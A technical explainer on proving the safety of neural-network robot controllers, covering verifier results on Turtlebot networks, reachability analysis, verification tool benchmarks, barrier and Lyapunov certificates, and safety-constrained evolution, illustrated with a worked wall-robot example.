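Amir and colleagues' Turtlebot study allows a direct comparison between testing and proof. The team trained networks with three reinforcement learning algorithms (DDQN, Reinforce and PPO), using 52 random seeds for each. They kept five networks per seed from different stages of training, or 260 per algorithm. All 780 networks were highly successful in training. The team then checked six properties with Marabou, a successor to Reluplex that is sound and complete.

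Three of the properties concern collisions, one each for an obstacle straight ahead, 30 degrees to the left and 30 degrees to the right. The other three concern loops in which the robot turns on the spot forever, either alternating between right and left or circling in one direction.

A loop involves several decisions, so the query has to contain several copies of the network and relate their inputs. The team made this easier by using a robot that turns 30 degrees at a time and has sensors 30 degrees apart. After a right turn, only one reading is new, because every other sensor reads what its neighbour to the right read before. An alternating loop then takes two copies of the network, and a full circle takes twelve, with 384 ReLU units in total.

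The table gives the number of networks, out of 260 per algorithm, for which Marabou found a violation:

| Property | DDQN | Reinforce | PPO | Undecided, all algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle ahead | 248 | 254 | 197 | 0 |
| Obstacle to the left | 259 | 255 | 196 | 0 |
| Obstacle to the right | 258 | 252 | 207 | 0 |
| Alternating loop | 260 | 145 | 214 | 1 |
| Full circle to the left | 56 | 5 | 26 | 233 |
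| Full circle to the right | 56 | 120 | 30 | 218 |

Altogether, 752 networks broke a collision property, and the only two that passed all six checks were both trained with PPO.

Collision queries usually took seconds, alternating loops took minutes, and full circles took hours. Of the 4,680 queries, 9.6 per cent reached the 12-hour limit. All of these were full-circle queries, about 29 per cent of which timed out. Each network has only 32 hidden units, but chaining twelve copies together made the problem difficult. The study dates from 2022, and current tools would probably do better.

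Further training sometimes produced a network that violated a full-circle property which an earlier network from the same run had satisfied. This happened in 21 cases with DDQN, 10 with Reinforce and 1 with PPO. A proof therefore applies only to the exact weights that the verifier checked, and any retraining requires a new proof.

The team also ran a gradient attack on every collision query. It found 67 per cent of the violations that Marabou found (1,421 of 2,126). The share was 88 per cent for Reinforce but only 53 per cent for DDQN, so anyone choosing networks by the attack's results would have thought the DDQN networks much safer than they are.

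This comparison is unfair to testing, though, because each attack started only from the middle of the permitted range and took 40 steps of 0.01. The direction of the target is an input scaled from 0 to 1, so the attack could only reach values between 0.1 and 0.9. More starting points would probably have found more violations. In the 2026 competition, a deliberately simple tool that finds counterexamples only by gradient search found 38 of the 47 in the ACAS Xu group. But no attack could have proved that a query has no violation, as Marabou did for 214 of the collision queries.

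### From the network to the robot

The finding that 752 of 780 networks were faulty does not show that nearly all of these robots would crash regularly. A network fails a query if even one permitted reading leads to the wrong action, however small a part of the permitted range such readings occupy. The query contains no probabilities, so it cannot give a failure rate. All five controllers that Corsi and colleagues later tested also had verified violations, but their measured collision rates were below 1 per cent.

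Amir and colleagues justify the broad preconditions by pointing out that a robot without a map can encounter any arrangement of obstacles. That makes every reading possible, but many would require several objects in unusual positions. The robot's own behaviour can also keep some readings from occurring. A controller that always turns away half a metre from an obstacle may never get within 18.5 centimetres of one, in which case a bad decision at that distance would do no harm. The team reproduced bad behaviour on the physical robot, so some of the violations are real. But the team does not report how many networks it tried or how often the robot failed, so the hardware trials don't supply a rate either.

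A pass also does not prove that a network never chooses the forbidden action. To compare the three algorithms fairly, the team counted a violation only if that action won by a clear margin. For each algorithm, they set this margin so that it exceeded the winning margin in 75 per cent of a sample of ordinary decisions. For PPO it was 4.821, so the two networks that passed might still drive into an obstacle at some reading where "forward" wins by less than that. More than 752 networks may therefore have at least one bad reading.

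The preconditions also leave out ordinary situations. If a wide, flat wall is directly ahead at distance d, the two neighbouring sensors, 30 degrees to either side, read d/cos 30°, or about 1.15d. The query requires these readings to be at least 20 centimetres, so it covers such a wall only when d is between 17.3 and 18.5 centimetres. A network could pass and still drive into a flat wall 15 centimetres ahead. The sensors may also miss an obstacle, because neighbouring beams are almost 10 centimetres apart at a distance of 18.5 centimetres. A chair leg in the robot's path can stand between them without changing any reading.

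A network can also satisfy collision properties by being too cautious, since a robot that never moves forward cannot break them. Amir and colleagues therefore used the verifier to measure how close an obstacle ahead must be before a network will not move forward under any permitted reading. The distance was about 0.42 metres for one of the two networks that passed and 0.88 metres for the other, on a robot whose sensors reach only 1 metre. The more cautious network might never reach a target near a wall.

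Even if a network satisfied every well-chosen property, the proof would cover only the network's outputs. The hand-written rule for the robot driving towards a wall, v = max(0, d − 0.5), is a network with one ReLU unit. A verifier can immediately prove that the commanded speed is between 0 and 0.7 metres per second for any d up to 1.2 metres, and that it is zero whenever the wall is within half a metre. Yet the sloping floor still carries the robot into the wall in a run where both properties hold at every step.

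## Proving where the robot can go over a fixed time

Reachability analysis covers the controller and the plant together, so it accounts for how the floor affects the robot's motion. For each step up to a chosen limit, it calculates a set containing every state the robot could be in. If none of these sets touches the unsafe region, no permitted run can enter that region within that time.

The software repeats one loop at every control step:

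1. Take the set of states that the robot may be in, beginning with the permitted starting states.
2. Bound the commands that the controller can give on this set. For a neural network, the bounds come from a verifier.
3. Push the states and commands through the plant model, together with every disturbance that the model permits.
4. Enclose the result in a shape that the software can store, leaving no reachable state outside.
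5. Check that the shape misses the unsafe set, then start again from this shape.

The exact reachable set rarely has a simple description, so the stored shape is usually an over-approximation, which contains the reachable set and some extra states. The extra states can cause false alarms but cannot make a proof wrong.

### Seven steps towards the wall

The wall robot starts between 1.0 and 1.2 metres away, commands v = max(0, d − 0.5) and moves to d − 0.1v + w, where w is at most a centimetre either way. As long as d is above 0.5, substituting the command into the plant gives

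next d = 0.9d + 0.05 + w

A larger d always leads to a larger next d, so following the two ends of the range is enough. After one step, the nearest possible position is 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.94 metres, and the furthest is 0.9 × 1.2 + 0.05 + 0.01 = 1.14 metres. The width stays at 0.20 because multiplying by 0.9 shrinks it to 0.18 and the disturbance adds 0.02.

Plain interval arithmetic first bounds the speed between 0.5 and 0.7 metres per second, then subtracts a tenth of the speed from the distance, again treating speed and distance as independent. It calculates the nearest position from a robot that is 1.0 metre away and drives at 0.7 metres per second, although only a robot 1.2 metres away drives that fast. Each step multiplies the width of the distance interval by 1.1 before adding the 0.02.

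| Step | Exact range of d | Width | Range from plain intervals | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 to 1.20 | 0.20 | 1.00 to 1.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.94 to 1.14 | 0.20 | 0.92 to 1.16 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.89 to 1.09 | 0.20 | 0.84 to 1.13 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.84 to 1.04 | 0.20 | 0.77 to 1.10 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.79 to 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.70 to 1.09 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.75 to 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.63 to 1.08 | 0.44 |
| 6 | 0.72 to 0.92 | 0.20 | 0.56 to 1.07 | 0.51 |
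| 7 | 0.69 to 0.89 | 0.20 | 0.50 to 1.08 | 0.58 |

By step 15 the interval range includes the wall. This is a false alarm, because no actual run can be closer than 0.52 metres at that step, but the tool can only return "unknown". Intervals also fail to prove that the robot comes within 0.7 metres of the wall, although it always does by step 18. That proof needs the whole range to lie below 0.7 metres, and the upper end never drops below 1.07.

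Cutting the starting range into pieces helps up to a point. Following 20 one-centimetre pieces separately and joining the results after seven steps reduces the width from 0.58 to 0.30. Infinitely thin pieces would still give 0.29, because intervals also lose the effect of earlier disturbances on the speed.

### Shapes that remember

The remedy is to store a formula instead of two end points. Write the starting distance as 1.1 + 0.1a, where a is any number between −1 and 1. After one step the distance is

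1.04 + 0.09a + 0.01b

where b, also between −1 and 1, stands for the disturbance. The speed was calculated from the same a, so its effect partly cancels. After seven steps there are seven disturbance terms, and the numbers in front of a and the disturbances add up to 0.10. The range is therefore 0.10 either side of 0.787, which is the exact answer.

A zonotope is the set of points reached by starting at a centre and adding a list of fixed directions, each multiplied by its own number between −1 and 1. In two dimensions it is a polygon whose opposite sides are parallel. Linear motion turns one zonotope into another with no error. Upright boxes lack this property, so they overestimate where a robot could be when it turns. If a square of possible positions rotates by 45 degrees, the upright box around it has to be √2 times as wide. Ten such turns, with a new box drawn after each, would give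 a box 32 times too wide, although the real square stays the same size.

Zonotopes lose some precision where the controller's formula bends. From step 18 the wall robot may be on either side of the half-metre mark, so no single straight line describes its speed. A zonotope tool can enclose the bend between two parallel lines, which makes the next range about a millimetre too wide. Star sets avoid this error by adding linear constraints on the multipliers, so the software can cut the set at the bend and follow both parts exactly. However, each uncertain unit in a network can double the number of parts.

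Most robots also have nonlinear dynamics, with sines, cosines and products of variables. Taylor models can handle these. *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* (Le, McCandless et al., 2026) defines a Taylor model as a polynomial plus an interval that bounds its error. For a heading θ of up to 0.1 radians either way, sin θ equals θ to within 0.00017. If the robot's speed is 1 + 0.1a and its heading is 0.1b, its sideways speed is therefore 0.1b + 0.01ab, to within 0.0002. The polynomial still records how the sideways speed depends on a and b, but the error interval does not, so errors can build up over many steps, as they did for the wall robot.

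Taylor models can also enclose the robot's movement between two control steps, so that the analysis does not miss a collision with a thin obstacle between checks. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics and Controllers* (Shen and Chou, 2026) describes the usual procedure. The software approximates the movement by a polynomial, picks a trial error interval, and recalculates the movement with that error included. If the recalculated error fits inside the trial interval, the enclosure is valid; otherwise, the software tries a wider interval.

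### A correct proof and a later collision

After 20 steps, the wall robot's exact range of distances from the wall is 0.47 to 0.67 metres, and it was no closer at any earlier step. This proves □ (d > 0) over [0, 20], but it does not rule out the collision at step 68.

An engineer can see a warning in the ranges, because from step 18 the near end moves steadily towards the wall. Running the loop for 68 steps finds the collision. But a robot that works for ten minutes at ten commands a second takes 6,000 steps, and proving that it never collides requires a different kind of argument.

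### Working backwards from the danger

Set propagation, the method described so far, follows one given controller forwards from its starting states. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which Manganaris and colleagues list as a separate field, works backwards from the unsafe states and can treat the commands as a free choice. For every state, it calculates the best safety margin that the robot can guarantee over the remaining time, assuming the best commands and the worst disturbances. For the wall robot the margin is the smallest distance to the wall, and the calculation is

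V₀(d) = d

Vₖ₊₁(d) = the smaller of d and max over v of min over w of Vₖ(d − 0.1v + w)

The robot can stay safe for k steps from d exactly when Vₖ(d) is positive. In continuous time, this recursion becomes the Hamilton-Jacobi equation, a partial differential equation.

If the hand-written rule fixes v, the calculation finds every dangerous starting distance at once. The robot can crash within 20 steps from any distance up to 0.20 metres, and within 60 steps from any distance up to 0.69 metres. If v can take any value from −0.7 to 0.7, so that the robot may reverse, every start above zero is safe, because reversing at full speed moves the robot seven centimetres away from the wall per step and the worst disturbance pushes it back only one. The fault is therefore in the rule, and a better controller could keep this robot off the wall on the same slope. Forward propagation of the hand-written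 rule could not have shown this. Le and colleagues note that the main use of Hamilton-Jacobi methods in control is to design controllers that are safe from the outset.

Both methods need a plant model and bounds on the disturbances. They differ most in how much memory they need. The standard Hamilton-Jacobi solver stores V on a grid. With 100 points per variable, a four-variable cart and pole needs 100 million points, and a 12-variable quadrotor would need 10²⁴, so full grids are rarely practical beyond about six variables. A linear Taylor model of the kind Shen and Chou use takes 192 numbers for 12 variables and about 5,500 for 72.

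A grid can represent a safe region of any shape, including one with holes, and its error does not grow with every step as a box's does. But the solver only approximates V between grid points, so the result is not a strict proof unless someone also bounds that error. Set propagation gives a strict enclosure, which may be too large to prove anything.

Zonotopes can also be used to calculate reachable sets backwards in time. In *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*, Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025) calculate sets from which some permitted command takes a simple car model into the next set, whatever the disturbance. An extra state in a forward set causes at worst a false alarm. Backward sets must err on the small side, because the car might not be able to reach the next set from a state included by mistake.

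### What the tools can prove

An annual comparison at the ARCH workshop on verifying continuous and hybrid systems shows how far set propagation gets with neural network controllers. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, report the results of four tools on 12 problems, all run on the same hardware. The controllers are small, with at most about a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. The table gives a selection for three of the tools:

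| Problem | State variables | Hidden layers of the controller | Horizon | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car following a braking car | 6 | 5 of 20 units | 5 s, 50 steps | proved, 3.2 s | proved, 2.9 s | proved, 0.5 s |
| Wheeled vehicle reaching a target | 4 | 1 of 500 | 10 s, 50 steps | proved, 8 s | proved, 11 s | proved, 7 s |
| Navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 2 of 64 | 6 s, 30 steps | proved, 412 s | proved, 135 s | not proved |
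| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 2 of 64 | 6 s, 30 steps | proved, 2.3 s | proved, 22 s | proved, 7.6 s |
| Quadrotor reaching a set height | 12 | 3 of 64 | 5 s, 50 steps | proved, 33 s | proved, 58 min | not proved |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 of 256 | 40 s, 40 steps | not proved | not proved | not proved |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 4 | not stated | 10 s, 500 steps | smaller start only, 227 s | not proved | not proved |

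The number of variables is a poor guide to difficulty. CORA proved the quadrotor's behaviour in half a minute, but nobody has yet proved that the spacecraft in the docking problem, which has a third as many variables, obeys its speed limit. That limit depends on the spacecraft's distance from the target, a nonlinear condition that the tools struggle to handle. Simulated runs look stable, but the set CORA computes to enclose them grows very rapidly.

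A tool that fails on the full problem can sometimes find a proof for a smaller set of starting states. JuliaReach proved the docking rule after the range of starting velocities was halved. For the quadrotor, it needed a starting range a hundredth as wide in each of six variables, or a trillionth of the original volume. CORA's result for the cart and pole covers a starting range 40 per cent as wide in each of four variables, or under 3 per cent of the original volume. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the cart and pole's frequent control steps, one every 0.02 seconds, make the enclosures grow.

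CROWN-Reach solved the harder problems by splitting the set of starting states into pieces. It used 1,024 pieces for the quadrotor and 640 for the ordinary navigation controller, but only 25 for a navigation controller of the same size that was trained to be robust. CORA was about 180 times faster on the robust controller than on the ordinary one. The way a network is trained can therefore affect how hard it is to verify more than its size does.

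The tools also find real violations. For example, a model aeroplane leaves its safe range within 0.7 seconds if every uncertain starting value is at its maximum. Ordinary simulation has small numerical errors, so CORA uses reachability analysis to enclose such a run before it reports a violation.

The verdict can depend on how the problem is modelled. In a closed-loop test of aircraft collision avoidance, the pilot may choose among several accelerations after each advisory. For one starting climb rate, CORA and CROWN-Reach both proved ten seconds of safe separation when the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, but both found a violation when the pilot always picks the worst one. The specification requires safety for every choice, so a proof for the middle choice alone does not show that the system meets it.

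The other problem is a pendulum whose controller updates its command every twentieth of a second. Three tools proved that the pendulum enters its permitted range within half a second and stays there for the rest of the one-second test. The fourth, immrax, models the command as changing continuously, and in that model the pendulum enters the range too late.

The tools can settle almost the same set of problems as in 2025, although JuliaReach became up to three and a half times faster. Their results never conflicted on a problem they modelled in the same way, which is some evidence that the tools are correct.

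### Seventy-two variables in a fifth of a second

Shen and Chou's tool, DiffReach, reduces the running time by doing the calculation on a graphics processor. It also removes a source of error found in several earlier tools, which convert the Taylor model to intervals before they analyze the network and so lose dependences, much as the plain intervals did for the wall robot. DiffReach instead passes a linear formula into the network analysis and gets a linear formula back.

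Shen and Chou's largest test was a simulated group of six quadrotors with 72 state variables in total, each quadrotor drawn towards the centre of the group as if by a spring. DiffReach took 0.20 seconds to enclose 100 steps, or two seconds of flight, compared with 0.14 seconds for a single quadrotor. For the position variables, the enclosure was on average 1.37 times as wide as the spread of 100,000 sampled runs. Samples can miss the extremes, so the enclosure probably exceeds the true spread by less than this. They do not give the size of a controller network for this test, so it is better evidence of how DiffReach handles large plants than of how it handles large controllers.

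A simulated arm with ten joints has only 40 variables, but its motion was harder to bound tightly. Over 100 steps, or one second, the computed range for the arm's tip was 1.75 times as wide as the sampled range in one direction and 1.96 times as wide in the other. Splitting the set of starting states into 512 pieces reduced these ratios to 1.53 and 1.44, and the calculation still took only 0.39 seconds.

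Long horizons remain difficult even at this speed. For a quadrotor controller with two hidden layers of 64 units, the typical enclosure had 1.9 times the sampled volume over the original horizon and 18.6 times over a horizon five times as long. These figures exclude runs in which the enclosure became infinite, as it did in 42 per cent of the long-horizon runs. Splitting the starting range of the three tilt angles into eight pieces lowered that share to 24 per cent.

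The hardware test involved a much smaller problem, in which a Kuka arm pushed a T-shaped block to a goal. The problem had five state variables. The learned model of the pushing had three layers of 96 units, and the controller had two layers of 64. The planner recalculated its path and the reachable sets about ten times a second, which shows that the method can run during operation. Shen and Chou present the test as a demonstration and report no success rate. The guarantee applies to the learned model of the block's motion, which may differ from how the real block moves. Shen and Chou also name contact as an open difficulty for the method, and a walking robot makes and breaks contact at every step.

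### Controllers with memory

Every controller in the ARCH comparison is a feedforward network, which has no memory. Evolution often produces recurrent networks, whose memory is part of the closed loop's state, along with the robot's position and speed. The analysis has to track both the controller's memory and the robot's motion, and how they are related.

Suppose the wall robot averaged its current and previous distance readings, which were equal at the start. After one step, the current reading is between 0.94 and 1.14 metres and the previous one is between 1.0 and 1.2. An analysis that tracked the two ranges separately would have to include a previous reading of 1.2 with a current one of 0.94, a drop of 26 centimetres. No actual run contains this pair, because the robot can move at most eight centimetres in a step.

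One solution is to unroll the network into a chain with one copy per time step, as in the Turtlebot's full-circle queries, but the chain grows with the number of steps. Another is to replace the recurrent network with a smaller feedforward one that over-approximates it. This takes less computation, but the verifier can return "unknown".

*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) avoids both. At each step, its method pairs memory values with new inputs, keeping only pairs that come from the same starting state. It represents the result as a hybrid zonotope, in which some multipliers can only be −1 or 1. Each setting of these multipliers gives a separate piece, so one hybrid zonotope can describe a set made of many pieces. Every ReLU unit that could be on or off adds one such multiplier, and the resulting set is exact.

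The method was tested on a simulated pair of carts connected by springs and dampers, with four state variables. A recurrent network with four memory units modeled the carts, and another with eight imitated a conventional controller. The analysis ran to the fifth time step, 0.4 seconds after the start. By then nine units could be either on or off, which allows up to 512 combinations. To save computation, the user can limit how many units the method treats exactly. With a limit of two, the computed sets of reachable states were larger but still contained the exact sets.

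The method also works backwards. Zhang and Xu chose an unsafe region and calculated all the starting states that lead into it at the fifth time step, along with the runs from those states. This gives an engineer every counterexample for that time step at once, whereas a search would find them one by one.

They report no run time, and the proof covers only 12 memory units over less than half a second, far short of what a working robot would need. An evolved controller with a few dozen recurrent neurons could have hundreds of uncertain units within a few seconds. That is too many to treat exactly, and over-approximation would bring back the false alarms. The proof also assumes that all memory values start at zero, which can be true of a robot that has just been switched on but not of one that begins its next task without clearing its memory.

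## Proving safety for all time with certificates

Reachability analysis proves safety only up to its last step. To prove that a robot never fails, an engineer can instead look for an invariant set, which is a set of states that the closed loop never leaves once inside. The set must contain every starting state and no unsafe state. Checking that a set is invariant requires considering only one step of the motion. If every state in the set leads to a state in the set under every permitted disturbance, the robot is still inside after one step, and the same argument applies to every later step.

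The robot driving towards a wall has no such set under its original rule, v = max(0, d − 0.5). Below 0.5 metres it cannot counter a push of a centimetre per step, so an invariant set that contains d must also contain d − 0.01, d − 0.02, and so on down to the wall. The same push also brings the robot below 0.5 metres from any permitted start further away.

Now let the robot reverse, with the rule v = d − 0.5. At every distance the closed loop is then

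next d = 0.9d + 0.05 + w

and the interval from 0.4 to 1.2 metres is invariant. As in the reachability calculation, it is enough to check the two ends, each under its worst disturbance:

from 0.4 metres: 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.40

from 1.2 metres: 0.9 × 1.2 + 0.05 + 0.01 = 1.14

Both results lie inside the interval. At 0.4 metres the robot reverses by a centimetre per step, which cancels the strongest push. The interval contains all the permitted starting distances and does not touch the wall, so □ (d > 0) holds with no time limit.

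### Barrier functions

A set with several state variables has a whole surface as its border instead of two ends. Engineers therefore describe the set by a function B that is zero or negative inside it and positive outside. B is a barrier function, and proves safety for all time, if

- B(x) ≤ 0 at every starting state,
- B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state, and
- B(next x) ≤ 0 whenever B(x) ≤ 0, for every permitted disturbance.

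For the reversing robot, B(d) = (d − 0.4)(d − 1.2) meets all three conditions. It is zero at the ends of the interval, negative between them, and 0.48 at the wall.

If the model describes continuous motion instead of steps, the robot cannot leave the set without passing through a state where B is exactly zero. Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, therefore require only that B is falling at those border states:

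∇B(x) · f(x) < 0 wherever B(x) = 0

where f(x) is the rate at which the state changes and ∇B is the gradient of B. A robot that moves in steps could jump over the border, so the check has to cover the whole set.

The related condition for a control barrier function requires only that some permitted command keeps the robot inside the safe region. Run-time guards use this condition to correct unsafe commands.

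### Lyapunov functions

A barrier function shows that the robot stays out of danger, but not that it reaches its target. A Lyapunov function V can show both. It is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and decreases along every run, much as friction drains a swinging pendulum's energy until the pendulum hangs still.

For the reversing robot without disturbances, V(d) = (d − 0.5)² is a Lyapunov function. Each step multiplies d − 0.5 by 0.9 and therefore V by 0.81, so the robot converges to the half-metre mark. Under the original rule, a robot closer than half a metre stays where it is, so V stops falling.

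Since V never rises, every set of the form V(x) ≤ ρ is invariant. If one of these sets contains all the starting states and no unsafe ones, V also proves safety. But disturbances can push V up near the target. Li and colleagues' tutorial on α,β-CROWN gives a condition that allows for this. If V loses at least a fraction κ of its value per step and the disturbance adds back at most ν, the set V(x) ≤ ρ is invariant for every ρ of at least ν/κ. With V(d) = |d − 0.5|, V shrinks by a tenth per step and the disturbance adds back at most 0.01, so ν/κ is 0.1. Once the robot is within 10 centimetres of the half-metre mark, it therefore stays within that distance.

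### Training a network to be the certificate

Barrier and Lyapunov functions are both certificates. Guessing one is easy for a robot with one variable and a one-line rule, but hard for a neural network controller. Researchers therefore often train a second network to serve as the certificate. Peruffo, Ahmed and Abate describe the usual procedure in *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models* (2020):

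1. Train the network on a sample of states until it meets the conditions at all of them.
2. Let a solver search the whole state space for a state that violates a condition.
3. If the solver finds one, add it to the training data and train again.
4. If the solver proves that there is none, the network is a valid certificate.

This is called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, or CEGIS. *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates* (2020) describes a version that trains the controller and the certificate at the same time.

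The training can use any shortcut, because the guarantee comes entirely from the solver. A learned certificate proves nothing until a sound solver accepts it, even if it meets the conditions almost everywhere. For example, the false claim that the original wall robot never gets closer than 0.3 metres corresponds to B(d) = 0.3 − d. This function has the right sign at all the starting states and at the wall. The loop also stays inside the claimed set for the next step from every distance of 0.31 metres or more. That condition fails only between 0.30 and 0.31 metres, where a push of a centimetre takes the robot out. If a tester checks 100 random distances between 0.3 and 1.2 metres, all of them miss this band about one time in three. The tester would then accept a false certificate for a robot that can hit the wall at step 68.

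A solver would find the band at once. Training might then lower the claimed distance from 0.3 to 0.25 metres, but that would only move the band to between 0.25 and 0.26 metres. No distance above zero works, so the cycle repeats until time runs out.

Li, Zhong and colleagues had seen the same problem on larger systems before they wrote the tutorial. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) describes how they trained controllers together with Lyapunov functions for a cart and pole and for a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. After the first stage of training, every candidate passed a test on simulated runs, but a gradient-based search found states that violated the Lyapunov condition for every one. A second stage of counterexample-guided training fixed them. When the team skipped the first stage, counterexamples accumulated and no candidate passed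 even the simulated runs, so the method seems to depend heavily on a good starting point.

### How large a system a solver can check

The same study compares checking times for α,β-CROWN and dReal, a general solver for nonlinear formulas that much of the earlier work used. The volumes are averages over five training runs.

| System | State variables | Volume of the region | α,β-CROWN | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
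| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 58 | 3.9 s | 10.9 hours |
| Pendulum with a strong motor | 2 | 2,947 | 3.6 s | 25 minutes |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 306 | 21 hours | no result |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 6 | 6.6 million, not proved | 58 hours, smaller set only | not reported |
| Full quadrotor | 12 | 1.2 billion, not proved | not reported | not reported |

The volumes depend on each system's units, so they cannot be compared between rows. For the cart and pole, the volume of 306 is about 330 times the best earlier result, but that result was for a different controller, so the ratio does not show how much of the truly safe region either certificate covers.

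Going from two state variables to four increased the checking time from seconds to most of a day. With six variables, α,β-CROWN could prove only that the quadrotor never leaves a smaller set around its target, not that it reaches the target. With 12, Li and colleagues had to rely on simulation. More than a million simulated runs converged, although long searches still often found states that violate the Lyapunov condition.

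Verification time depends less on the size of the certificate network than on how many pieces the verifier has to split the state space into. In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) checked a network with two layers of 64 units in 1.7 seconds, while dReal took over ten minutes. A network with 512 hidden units took them 145 seconds. Their slowest case took 36 minutes with only 128 hidden units, and the verifier examined three million pieces.

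Kranzlmüller and colleagues avoid the separate check by training on whole sets of states instead of samples. Their training error is an upper bound on the violation over each set, so an error of zero is a proof. They found a certificate in all ten attempts on each of 13 test systems, and needed about a second for those with eight and nine variables. However, none of these systems contained a neural network controller, which would make the loop harder to bound.

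By far the largest certified system is a network of oscillators laid out like a power grid, with 13,659 state variables. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, certified it in 13 minutes. Their method works for monotone systems, in which raising one variable never lowers any variable at the next step. The wall robot is monotone, so checking the two ends of the interval was enough. In higher dimensions, it is enough to check two opposite corners of each box. Most robots are not monotone. For example, turning a car left takes it further left but less far forward. Alavi and colleagues point out that a non-monotone system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, but their largest examples did not need this step.

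### When disturbances have no upper limit

If the disturbances follow a normal distribution, a very large push is always possible, however unlikely, and the interval from 0.4 to 1.2 metres is no longer invariant. A certificate can then still limit the probability of failure. Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, use a function V with these properties:

- V(x) ≥ 0 everywhere,
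- V(x) ≤ 1 at every starting state,
- V(x) ≥ β at every unsafe state, and
- until the robot reaches the goal or an unsafe state, V falls on average.

The robot then reaches the goal before any unsafe state with probability at least 1 − 1/β, because the average of V over all possible runs starts at 1 or less and never rises. If a fraction p of runs ends in an unsafe state, those runs alone contribute at least pβ to the average, so p can be at most 1/β. A 95 per cent guarantee requires β = 20.

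A similar argument covers a robot that has no goal and works for a fixed number of steps T. If V is never negative and rises by at most c per step on average, the probability that it reaches β within T steps is at most

(V(start) + cT)/β

The choice of V determines how useful this bound is. Suppose the reversing robot works for ten minutes, or 6,000 steps, under normally distributed disturbances with a standard deviation of 5.8 millimetres. Let s be 0.5 minus the robot's distance from the wall in metres, or zero if the robot is more than half a metre away. With V = s², V is 0.25 at the wall and rises by at most 0.000033 per step on average, so the bound on the probability of a collision is 80 per cent. Using V = exp(1500s²) instead gives a bound below 10⁻¹⁶⁰.

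Checking these conditions is at least as slow as checking the ordinary ones. The calculation by Kong and colleagues took about 32 hours for a test system with five variables and a guarantee of 95 per cent. Training a controller and a certificate together for a three-variable model of NASA's XV-15 tilt-rotor aircraft took 23 hours.

They also offer a much faster method that checks the conditions only at random states. With a million samples, it handled ten variables in 94 seconds and showed, with very high confidence, that the conditions hold on all but at most 0.013 per cent of the state space. The bound on the failure probability applies only if the conditions also hold in that remaining part. A small exception can matter a great deal. The false certificate for the original wall robot fails in a band covering about 1 per cent of the range, but every run that ends in a collision passes through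 that band.

### When no certificate turns up

A check can fail because the proposed certificate is wrong, even when the robot is safe. On a slope twice as steep, the interval from 0.4 to 1.2 metres is no longer invariant for the reversing robot, because from 0.4 metres it can move to 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.39 metres. But the interval from 0.3 to 1.2 metres is invariant, so the robot is still safe.

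In principle, every safe robot has a barrier function. Alavi and colleagues state this as a standard result for systems that move in steps. If the robot is safe, the set of all states it can ever reach is invariant and contains no unsafe state, so a function that is 0 on this set and 1 everywhere else meets all three conditions. But such a function may be far too irregular for a small network to represent, and training may not find a simpler one that exists.

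This happens in practice. In a comparison by Kranzlmüller and colleagues, FOSSIL, an established CEGIS tool, failed in three of ten attempts on a system with six variables and in two of ten on one with eight. The three other tools proved both systems safe every time. On one system with three variables, the success rate of their own method ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, depending on the shape of the network and how finely the software divided the state space.

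A valid certificate may also cover much less than the full safe region. The reversing robot avoids the wall from any starting distance above zero, but the Lyapunov function V(d) = |d − 0.5| cannot prove this for any permitted start. Its sets extend equally far on both sides of 0.5 metres, so a set that reaches 1.0 metre also includes the wall. The interval from 0.4 to 1.2 metres covers the permitted starts but leaves out the safe distances below 0.4 metres.

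Such losses multiply across variables. A certificate that covers half of the safe range in each of six variables covers only a sixty-fourth of the safe volume. For a quadrotor, Curcio and colleagues found statistical support for a region 224 times as large as the certified one. The certificate may therefore fall only moderately short in each variable.

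## Putting the proof inside evolution or training

If developers verify a controller only once it is finished, a failure wastes all the effort of training it. They can instead run the checks during evolution or training, favouring candidates that pass and using the counterexamples from those that fail to guide the search.

### Tripling the score of safe programs

In *Genetic Programming with Guaranteed Constraints*, Johnson (2002) did this with a simulated robot that had to follow a moving target around a square of 200 by 200 units. The robot always had to stay to the right of a moving barrier that ran from the top of the square to the bottom.

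The population held 50 candidate programs of 20 statements each, and the robot ran the program being tested once per time step. A statement moved the robot one unit left, right, up or down, either always or only if a sensor reading met a condition. In each time step a program earned 50 points minus the robot's distance from the target, or nothing if the target was more than 50 units away. Johnson added up these points over 50 training runs of 1,000 steps each.

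To check the barrier rule, the software analysed the program without running it. It tracked the minimum and maximum distance the robot could have moved right so far in the current step, starting from (0, 0). An unconditional move right changes this to (1, 1). If the next statement is "if sensor 3 is active, move right", the pair becomes (1, 2), because the sensor may or may not be active. After the last statement, the lower number is the least the robot will move right, whatever the sensor readings. The barrier can move at most 5 units per step, so a program passed if it was certain to move the robot more than 5 units right whenever the robot was close to the barrier.

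Johnson multiplied the score of every passing program by three, and the score of programs with a guaranteed minimum between 0 and 5 by 1.8, which rewarded partial progress. A program's chance of selection was proportional to the result, so a safe program with 400,000 points was as likely to be selected as an unsafe one with 1.2 million. The software also copied the best safe program unchanged into each new generation, and never reported an unsafe program as a success.

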